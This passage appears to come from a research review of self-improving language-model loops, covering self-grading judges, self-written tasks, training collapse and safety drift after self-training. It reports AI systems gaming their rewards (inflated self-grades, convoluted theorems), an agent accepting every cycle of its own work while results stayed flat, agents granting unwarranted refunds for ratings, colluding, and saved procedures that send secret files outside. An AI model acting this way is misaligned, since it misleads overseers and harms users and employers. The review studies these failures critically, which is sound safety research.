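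The evidence that the ranking changed is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4 about 51% of the time before the first round, 55% after the second and 57% after the fourth. With so few pairs, chance alone could move these figures by several points. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement didn't last. The grades had clearly inflated, but there is little sign that the ranking got worse.

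A judge could also change many of its verdicts and still agree with humans equally often, if as many changes moved toward the human verdicts as away from them. A more direct test would be to have the old and new judges rank the same answers, then count the pairs they order differently.

In the Selfgrade condition, a model that gives every answer the top grade no longer ranks them. It might still pick the better of two summaries if asked to compare them. The policy has learned to get high grades even when that makes it worse at the task, which is closer to a changed goal than a loss of accuracy would be. But the behaviour could also be a narrow habit of writing a high number after a grading prompt.

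### A loop that accepted every cycle

An agent can approve its own work too readily even if nobody retrains it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes an agent that worked on a consumer web service for 61 cycles over six weeks, judging each cycle from its own transcript. The agent accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing were flat or at zero. It even noted the stagnation in some of its analyses, and accepted those analyses as progress too.

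One deployment can show that this is possible, but not how common it is or what causes it. All 57 acceptances came from the same rule, which required a new analytical frame, and a language model can nearly always supply one. Without a comparison service, nobody can tell whether the product would have attracted users under a different evaluator. The agent switched from analysis to shipping after its operators tied acceptance to real outcomes, but that is a single before-and-after comparison. The paper presents the case only as motivation.

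Its evidence about causes comes from a small experiment. An agent edited a sign-up page, and a simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many people would sign up. The page began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which edits to keep, with three runs of six cycles for each way. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the edits failed to raise sign-ups.

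| Who decides | Accepted edits that didn't help | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The stronger model's acceptance rates work out to five of the eight edits that helped and four of the ten that didn't. This gives a generation-verification gap of about 11 percentage points, though 18 edits are too few to rule out chance. On another task, the page had to meet five written requirements that the judge could check in the files. The stronger model made no such errors there, but when the agent judged its own edits, half of those it accepted still achieved nothing.

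The paper concludes that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. The contrast between the two tasks supports this, but the experiment used only one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on the simulator's setup. The researchers also changed their main measure after drafting the plan. The original measure counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect, so it missed harmful ones, and all three ways of deciding scored zero on it.

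## How self-written tasks degrade, and what filtering them changes

An agent that writes its own tasks decides what it practises, so the tasks could drift away from anything the designers wanted it to learn, even if a perfect scorer marked every answer. Most task generators earn reward for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, because difficulty is easier to measure than usefulness. But a task can be difficult because it is ambiguous or needlessly complicated, and practising such a task teaches the solver little.

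### Asymmetric self-play

Researchers trained task generators against solvers before language models could play either role. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one agent two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts in an environment for a while and then stops. In one version, Bob must return the environment to the state where Alice began. In the other, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. Leaving out a scaling constant, their rewards are

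Bob: −t_B

Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 10 to undo them, she earns nothing. If he needs 25, she earns 15. If he fails, he is counted as having used the remaining 70 steps, so she earns 70 − 10 = 60. A 5-step task that he fails would earn her 75 − 5 = 70. Alice therefore earns most from the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is likely to be just beyond his current ability.

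Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small environments with predictable moves, Bob ends up taking the shortest route between any two states. If he took a longer route than necessary, Alice could earn reward by setting that task and taking the shortest route herself. She runs out of such tasks only when all of Bob's routes are as short as possible.

The argument relies on two features of the set-up. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, so every task is possible in the version with resets. The environment also determines whether Bob has succeeded, so the check is external even though the paper calls the rewards internal. A language model that writes a task in words has neither safeguard by default.

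### Paying for difficulty

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) uses a Python interpreter for both safeguards. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. The generator's prompt includes a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. If a task is built on a new program, the filter requires that the program run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages and give the same output when run twice.

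The solver attempts each task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the generator's reward is 1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore highest when the success rate is just above zero, although the paper describes it as highest for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once, 0.5 for four times, and 0.125 for seven.

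After training only on code tasks it had written itself, a 7-billion-parameter coding model improved its average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its average on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%.

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *R-Zero*, applies the idea to problems with no interpreter to check them. The solver attempts a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of attempts that give that answer, the generator earns

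1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. If 5 of 10 attempts agree, the generator earns 1 before the penalty. If 3 or 7 agree it earns 0.6, and if all 10 agree it earns nothing. A filter then keeps only the questions with p close to one half.

This filter discards the questions on which a majority vote is most trustworthy. Shafayat and colleagues, who got stable training from majority votes on hard problems, kept the problems with the highest agreement. R-Zero needs questions hard enough to learn from, but there is less reason to trust the pseudo-label when the solver's attempts disagree more. A generator that improves as fast as the solver would keep the questions in this range, so the solver's improvement doesn't by itself make the labels more reliable.

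Training on a fixed collection of questions avoids part of this problem because they can't change in response to the solver. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-label accuracy on its unlabelled problems rose steadily over three rounds.

### Useless tasks that earn full pay

Suppose R-Zero's generator writes the question "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" The answer is 4 or 5, depending on whether both ends count. If half the solver's attempts give each answer, agreement is 50% and the question gets the maximum reward. A well-posed problem that the solver is just learning to solve could get the same reward. Training on the ambiguous question teaches the solver to pick one reading, and whichever answer that reading gives is then treated as correct.

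The interpreter in Absolute Zero removes many ambiguous tasks but does not filter out pointless ones. The solver might fail six of eight attempts at a program with forty arbitrary additions, which would earn the generator 0.75. A program that teaches the solver a useful algorithm would earn the same if the solver failed it as often. The check for consistent output can also miss unpredictable programs because it runs each one only twice. If a program prints one of two outputs at random, with equal chances, the two runs match half the time. The solver then has a 50% chance of matching the recorded output, so the generator would earn about 0.5.

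*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude such tasks when training a model to call software tools. Its generator writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call. The generator gets the full difficulty reward for tasks whose success rate falls within a band around 50%, and the reward declines gradually outside that band. A task that no attempt solves gets no difficulty reward, because it is probably ill-posed, ambiguous or impossible.

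Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tool is available, that the call includes every required parameter, and that the call's values appear in the request. These checks don't establish that the call does what was requested, so Acikgoz and colleagues have the solver rate how well the request and the call fit together. The filter then keeps tasks on which the solver's attempts consistently match the generator's call. The generator and solver start from the same base model, so a task can pass if both misread the request in the same way.

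### Harder theorems that didn't help

The clearest evidence that useless tasks can come to dominate comes from formal mathematics, where a compiler checks every proof, so wrong proofs earn no reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In each round, the solver attempted every target theorem eight times. For each theorem not yet solved, the generator wrote a related but simpler one for the solver to practise on.

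The generator's reward was the product of two scores. The first was 1 minus the solver's success rate, set to zero for theorems the solver never proved and for the easiest 30% in the batch. The second came from a Guide, a copy of the starting model, which rated how relevant the new theorem was to its target and how clearly the generator had stated it.

Without the Guide, the generator learned to write theorems with long conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. "A or B or C" can be proved by proving just one part, so these theorems can be confusing and still provable, which probably made them a good source of reward. Without the Guide, the generator produced far more solvable theorems, but the solver proved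 fewer targets.

The effect on the solver was modest, however. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of targets solved and estimated that the solver would solve 67.1% in the long run with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimates varied by 1.1 points in robustness checks, so the 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty. The solver kept training on the original targets throughout, which limited the harm from bad practice theorems.

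The targets seem to have mattered more than the Guide. When the researchers removed both the Guide and the instruction to write theorems related to particular targets, the generator still produced many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than when it trained on the targets alone. An agent in a fully closed loop is closer to this case because it has no outside list of target problems.

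Freezing the generator stopped it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon learned to prove most of the theorems the generator could write, so the supply of useful practice theorems shrank. Training with the frozen generator worked better than training on the targets alone, but worse than training with a generator that kept learning without the Guide.

The full method's estimated long-run solve rate was 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per theorem. The full method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it used twice as many attempts.

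This is a success for self-written tasks, but it depends on several outside checks. The compiler judged the proofs, and the targets guided the generator. The researchers also looked through theorems from a long test run, identified flaws, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. They trained the Guide only on 2,048 examples, to teach it the output format, and then froze it. They expect that harder problems will eventually require a Guide that learns, which would bring back the risk that the standard changes during training.

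The solver can also cause the generator to stop learning, even when every reward for a proof is correct. With CISPO, a policy-gradient method that compares attempts in groups, the solver quickly became almost deterministic, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The generator earns no reward in either case, so it no longer had a signal to learn from.

### What happened when R-Zero ran longer

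Huang and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised one 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning by 3.81 points. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested the model on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem:

| Round | Single-attempt accuracy | At least one of eight correct | Different correct methods per problem |
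|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The absolute accuracies are low because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Some of the fall might come from changes in how the model wrote its answers. But sharpening alone would usually reduce variety without lowering average single-attempt accuracy, and both fell in this model.

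Wang and colleagues blame a lack of new information. Their measure, learnable information gain, compares the text of consecutive rounds. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round, then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. If ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token under that small model, the gain in round t is

C_t = ℓ(round t) − ℓ(round t − 1)

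A positive value means the new round is harder to predict than the old one. If the small model fits the old round perfectly, C_t equals the KL divergence of the new round's distribution from the old one's, plus the change in entropy.

In the 15-round run, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The researchers then monitored six training loops, including Absolute Zero, and found that C_t fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before each peak. Stopping each loop after two consecutive rounds below that threshold required no answer key and gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, within 0.83 points of the best checkpoint. Without stopping, the average was 39.0%.

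Absolute Zero declined even though an interpreter checks its tasks and answers. However, the comparison measured accuracy in mathematics, and Absolute Zero trains on code. The model may have become worse at applying its coding practice to mathematics without becoming worse at the tasks it trained on.

A gain of zero also doesn't mean that the tasks have stayed the same. Suppose one round contains four equally common kinds of task and the next contains only one of them. The KL divergence is ln 4 and the entropy falls by ln 4, so C_t is zero even though three kinds have disappeared. The zero is still a useful warning. It is more worrying that C_t could stay positive while the tasks become useless, for example if a generator starts writing strange, convoluted theorems, because new nonsense is also hard to predict. C_t detects repetition but doesn't measure whether new material is true or relevant.

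*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also attributes stagnation to a shortage of information that the model can learn. It argues that lasting progress requires a generator and solver that develop together in different roles, a system that can grow, and an active search for new information.

Outside data is one source of new information. When Wang and colleagues stopped the loop and added selected external problems, the average mathematics score rose from 53.55% to 55.67%. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds outside data earlier, by showing R-Zero's generator human-written examples and mixing human-written problems into training. Because both methods add outside data, their gains don't show that an agent could avoid the decline without it.

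### Seven combinations of rewards and filter

Pu and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks matters compared with the choice of rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps to predict the output of programs it had written, and varied three parts of the loop. The generator's answer key came from the interpreter or from the generator's own claim. The solver earned reward for matching the interpreter or for agreeing with its other attempts. The filter, which checked that a program ran and gave the same output twice, was on or off.

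They repeated the experiment in a small language that the model had not seen before. The language has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. Each valid expression evaluates to a single whole number, and the interpreter always returns the same result for the same expression.

| Filter | Generator's answer key | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
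| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, training succeeded with the filter and failed without it, whether answers were scored by agreement or by the interpreter. With the filter, scoring by agreement worked nearly as well as scoring by the interpreter. The filtered runs also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while the unfiltered runs collapsed on both.

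When agreement set the solver's reward and the filter was off, the attempts converged on the same wrong answers. The gap between reward and accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. Bad tasks were especially harmful because they earned the highest rewards. The solver's attempts could agree on an answer even when the task had no right one, and this earned more than uncertain work on a good task.

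The interpreter-scored solver failed for a different reason. The unfiltered generator wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects. Pu and colleagues say this made the reward uninformative. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it explains less fully why accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%, so the bad programs may also have taught it something harmful.

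In the small language, the interpreter-scored runs didn't collapse, because each expression has at most one valid output. The agreement-scored runs still collapsed. For example, an expression that divides by zero has no answer, but 16 attempts can agree on one. Agreement scoring can therefore fail even without the ambiguity of Python programs.

The improvements in the small language are less certain. Each accuracy figure comes from 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The filtered runs gained only 7 to 10 points, and the unfiltered run that scored 0.58 is indistinguishable from the filtered one that scored 0.60. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs for any combination. They also left out the eighth combination, which would pair the filter with a generator that relies on its own claims and a solver scored by the interpreter.

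Absolute Zero gives the generator no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, but Pu and colleagues give it the full reward of 1. Their generator can therefore earn the maximum from a program whose output nobody can predict. If the answer key is whatever the generator claims, it can also ask for 2 + 2 and claim that the answer is 5. All four unfiltered runs used rewards that encourage bad tasks, so their failure shows only that these rewards need a filter. A generator reward that penalised impossible tasks might do better.

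### Why better answers for the generator can speed up collapse

When the solver was scored on agreement among its attempts and the tasks were not filtered, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps if the interpreter supplied the generator's answer key. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a generator with an interpreter-supplied key writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer.

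But the filtered runs trained only on clean programs and stayed stable, so clean programs can't be enough to cause the collapse. The reward formulas suggest another explanation, which the paper doesn't test. A generator that supplies its own answer key can earn reward by making false claims about easy programs. The solver may keep answering those programs correctly for some time, because the false claims don't affect an agreement score. If the interpreter supplies the key, the generator has to write programs that the solver gets wrong to earn reward, and agreement then reinforces the wrong answers.

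The effect may also be specific to Python or to this pair of runs. In the small language, the run with the interpreter's answer key ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run without it.

### A small leak can become a large one

Pu and colleagues made the filter leak by admitting a share of the programs it should have rejected. They scored the solver by agreement, while the generator used its own answer key. The gap between reward and accuracy jumped at 5% leakage, and accuracy on held-out problems similar to the training problems collapsed between 20% and 40% leakage. This is earlier than theorems about noisy verifiers on fixed tasks would predict.

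The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the filter's leak rate and what the generator writes. If the generator writes nine bad programs for every good one, a filter with 5% leakage admits 0.45 bad programs for each good one, so 31% of the programs it admits are bad. If the generator then drifts to 99 bad programs for every good one, the same filter admits 4.95 bad programs for each good one, and the bad share rises to 83%. A theorem about a fixed set of tasks does not account for this feedback.

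In a further test, the filter stayed strict for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage. The model matched the fully filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the filtered run. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. This suggests that good early training doesn't protect a model from later leakage. But the result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which 5% leakage from the start left late accuracy at 0.668. Either the timing matters in a way the paper doesn't explain, or individual runs vary a lot.

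Under a strict filter, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the training pool late in training. The run with interpreter-based rewards learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived, improved more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old ones, and then stagnated. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the shortage of new problems came from the generator's limited ability to write ones of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

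### Is a strict filter enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability whatever the reward. Their results support this for three combinations of rewards on two kinds of task. But their filter is an outside check, so the results don't show that an agent could stay stable by filtering tasks with its own judgment. Tool-R0's filter relies partly on the solver's agreement, so it would be a weaker safeguard against errors that the generator and solver share.

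Experiments on curated problems also contradict the general claim. Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training collapsed even on DAPO problems, which came from a collection with known answers rather than from the unrestricted task-writing that ruined the unfiltered runs. Rahman and colleagues found that prolonged training with either majority voting or self-certainty failed for every model they tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

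Models trained by majority vote can collapse even on good problems, because they are rewarded for consistent answers whether or not those answers are correct. Much of their reasoning can remain intact when this happens. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that such models learned to put a consistent but wrong answer in the final-answer box, while the working before it stayed largely structured and performance on code and general knowledge barely changed.

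One possible reason the filtered Python runs survived is that they were too short to collapse. Pu and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps with 8 problems each, so the solver worked on at most 5,600 problems, counting repeats. The DAPO run used 16 problems per step and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Counted in problems, the filtered runs ended before the DAPO run began to fail. The unfiltered runs failed after about 1,600 problems, so the filter at least delayed collapse substantially.

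The KL penalty coefficient also differed, at 0.01 in the filtered runs and 0.001 in the DAPO run. A stronger penalty may slow the drift, but it is unlikely to explain the stability, because the unfiltered runs also used 0.01 and collapsed. In the simple sharpening formula, the odds of a favoured answer can still grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ with a coefficient of 0.01, so the penalty sets no practical limit.

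The number of different problems may matter more. The filtered Python pool began with 32 problems, whereas DAPO has 17,398. Fewer than 1% of generated problems were admitted late in training, so the pool grew by about one problem per step if all 128 generator outputs per step count towards the admission rate. He et al. found that majority-vote training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more, so the filter may have helped partly by keeping the pool small.

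None of these differences can be the whole explanation. The stable run by Shafayat and colleagues on high-agreement DAPO problems covered about 17,400 problems counting repeats, roughly three times as many as the longest filtered Python run, and its pool was large from the start. This subset stood out because the model's attempts already agreed, which usually means the majority answer is right.

The type of task could have given the filtered Python runs the same advantage. The model can trace a short, single-output program line by line, and the reward-accuracy gap of only 0.16 on the training tasks suggests that agreement usually meant a correct answer. On a competition problem, most attempts can make the same mistake even when there is one definite answer. The filter checks whether a program's output is consistent, but not whether the solver's usual answer matches it. The generator's reward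 favours programs on which the solver fails, but this small model ran short of new ones. A more capable generator might keep finding programs that pass the filter and that the solver consistently gets wrong.

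## Whether goals and safety behaviour drift as well as accuracy

A model that competently pursues a different outcome, even in situations unlike the ones it trained on, would be evidence of a new goal. A collapse in accuracy, such as when a model answers "1" to every problem, isn't evidence that its goal has changed.

To test whether majority-vote training has given a model the goal of agreeing with other copies of itself, researchers could set it unfamiliar tasks and let it look up either the correct answer or the other copies' answers. A model that had simply collapsed would still answer "1". A model with the new goal would look up the copies' answers and match them, even when the correct answer was just as easy to get. To show that self-training caused the new goal, the researchers would also need a comparison model trained for as long on human-written tasks with correct answers.

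Most researchers have measured safety behaviour rather than goals, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or protects private information. These results matter whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence about goals. A model may refuse less often without having a new goal, either because training has weakened its habit of refusing or because it can now carry out requests that it used to get wrong.

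### Safety after training on self-written tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. They tested several models whose weights had changed through self-training, including four from Absolute Zero. The table compares each model before and after training on three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code).

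| Starting model | Safe responses, HarmBench | Safe responses, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

SALAD-Bench has so many requests that chance can't explain the declines there. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 requests to refusing one. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7B models, tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

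Shao and colleagues observed the decline even without openly harmful content in the self-written tasks. Absolute Zero's interpreter rewarded only correct answers, and this outside check did not preserve behaviour that the reward did not measure.

It is less clear that writing its own tasks caused a model's decline, because the study compares each model only with its starting version. A model that trained for as long on human-written coding tasks might have declined just as much. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise the study for not separating the effects of self-improvement from chance and other causes, and cite earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. At least two of the four starting models were base models, which haven't had the training that normally teaches an assistant to refuse, so some of their "safe" responses may have been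 failed attempts to comply.

A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe responses on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%. One would expect this if the model had partly forgotten its habit of refusing, but the extra training could also have restored the refusals without reversing a deeper change.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which unlike a base model had already been through assistant training, also became less safe after training on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses its practice tasks from its recent failures, completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of tests before self-training and 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tests involving reCAPTCHA checks.

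An agent that gets better at using a computer will complete more harmful tasks even if its attitude to harm stays the same. Shao and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended an unsafe action, and this measure rose in most categories too. Before training, the agent refused harmful instructions outright. After training, it started editing when a user asked it to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. This greater willingness to follow harmful instructions could mean that the agent had learned to follow instructions in general, without any new aim of its own.

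### The "uh-oh moment" in Absolute Zero

The *Absolute Zero* paper reports an "uh-oh moment" in a run with Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering.

The model was planning a convoluted Python function whose output would be hard to predict, although the sentence sounds like a hostile goal. "Outsmarting" other machines is a grandiose description of a task generator's job, and the remark about humans could be imitating science fiction.

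One selected sample can't show how often the model made alarming statements, whether it made them before self-training, or whether they affected its behaviour. To find out, researchers could collect thousands of samples from before and after training and have people count the alarming statements without knowing which model wrote them. They would then need to test whether the model that made more of these statements also acted differently, for example by sabotaging a human's work when doing so wouldn't increase its reward.

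### Safety when only memory or tools change

Many agents improve by saving notes, instructions or small programs for later tasks, without changing their weights. Researchers can therefore test the same model with and without what it saved.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

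A longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this by replacing the saved notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The notes came only from harmless tasks. These are the shares of harmful web-browsing requests that each model carried out:

| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions of equal length |
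|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore seems to matter much more than their length. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the notes mostly described how to complete tasks rather than when to stop. But some of the increase came from greater competence. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on household tasks, 39% of the newly unsafe cases occurred mainly because the notes helped it produce output in the right format. Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

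Safety can also fall when neither the model nor its notes change. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the best way to arrange calls to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on coding problems. The search replaced a single attempt with three attempts and a step that picked one of them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always picked an attempt that complied whenever there was one, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 4.8% of the time. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but this rough calculation shows that refusals can fall sharply without any change in the model's goals.

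Another experiment by Shao and colleagues came closer to showing an agent pursuing a different outcome. They simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 of 100. It became much less safe after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. The agent was competently pursuing ratings at its employer's expense. However, the test used only ten queries at each checkpoint, and the agent's memory presented high ratings as a sign of success. In a separate test, leading models often made similar choices when given memories that the researchers had written by hand, but none did so without them.

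### Attributing failures to what the agent saved

To trace failures more directly, Das and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna a simulated personal assistant's workspace and let each agent revise its operating instructions, its memory procedures or its tools while doing ordinary tasks. They then froze each agent and compared it with a copy that had never revised anything. The revised agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unrevised ones failed none, while task completion rose from 35.7% to 47.2%.

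The contrast of 316 to 0 overstates the typical effect, because the researchers rewrote the test prompts to find cases where the revised agent failed and its unrevised copy stayed safe. Across every prompt tried in the search, the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unrevised ones failed 833 (24%). Even this eight-point difference may overstate the gap in ordinary use, because the prompts were written to widen it.

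In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the user asked. Reusing that tool elsewhere could expose private information even if the agent still aimed to protect it.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of saved procedures by deleting everything else between tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically during software development, that sends secret configuration files to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure. In a new session, someone asks for standard Git hooks, and the agent again writes one that sends the files.

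All 21 combinations of agent and learning method that Mao and colleagues tested saved unsafe procedures, and 15 of them caused harm in a new session. For one agent, checking procedures both when it saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. The results show that harmful instructions can persist after the conversation they came from ends. But 9 of the 21 tasks in each test sequence were malicious by design, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that writes its own tasks.

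In all these experiments, deleting the saved material leaves the original model intact. If an agent later trained on its own transcripts, the same behaviour could become part of its weights and be harder to reverse, though none of these studies tested that.

### Drift within a single context

A model can also change its behaviour as its context fills with a record of earlier actions and rewards. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, use the title phrase for a shift from trained behaviour to whatever the recent environment rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems, then let it work through up to five rounds of easy problems that didn't need the tool. The weights stayed fixed during these rounds. The table compares performance on hard problems with no history and after five rounds:

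| Model | Tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

This looks more like a model applying a lesson from easy problems to hard ones, where it doesn't hold, than the self-interested behaviour Han and colleagues describe. In their reward scheme, using the tool carried a penalty of 0.7 and reasoning without it a penalty of 0.2, while a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5. By using the tool less often, the GRPO-trained model avoided about 0.20 in penalties per hard problem on average, but it lost about 0.70 through lower accuracy, so it ended up with less reward.

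A second experiment is better evidence of a changed aim. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. GRPO training against collusion worked at first, cutting the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% when success required four colluders. Over three rounds, collusion rose when success required two or four colluders and fell, often to nearly zero, when it required six or eight.

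These agents changed their behaviour in both directions according to what was rewarded, which is closer to competently pursuing a different outcome. However, in Han and colleagues' published example, the agents discuss whether to "share" or keep information, so they may not have recognised sharing as the behaviour they were trained to avoid. Training also held up better in a bargaining game, where a DPO-trained model's breaches of its assigned role stayed low for six rounds while the untrained version's increased.

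Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested goals more directly. They stated a goal in the agent's system prompt, then put the agent in an environment that pushed it towards a competing goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the context got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

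This differs from drift through self-training because the weights don't change. If the agent's actions diverge from the written goal, someone can start again with an empty context. After self-training, a similar reset may be impossible unless someone saved an earlier copy of the weights. Researchers could still adapt the test by giving copies from before and after self-training the same conflict between goals, provided both copies could pursue either goal.

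### What drift monitors measure

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a "Goal Drift Index" for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It combines four measures of how much a model's output has changed, with the following weights:

- meaning, 0.38;
- statistical properties of the output, 0.29;
- structure and formatting, 0.21;
- vocabulary, 0.12.

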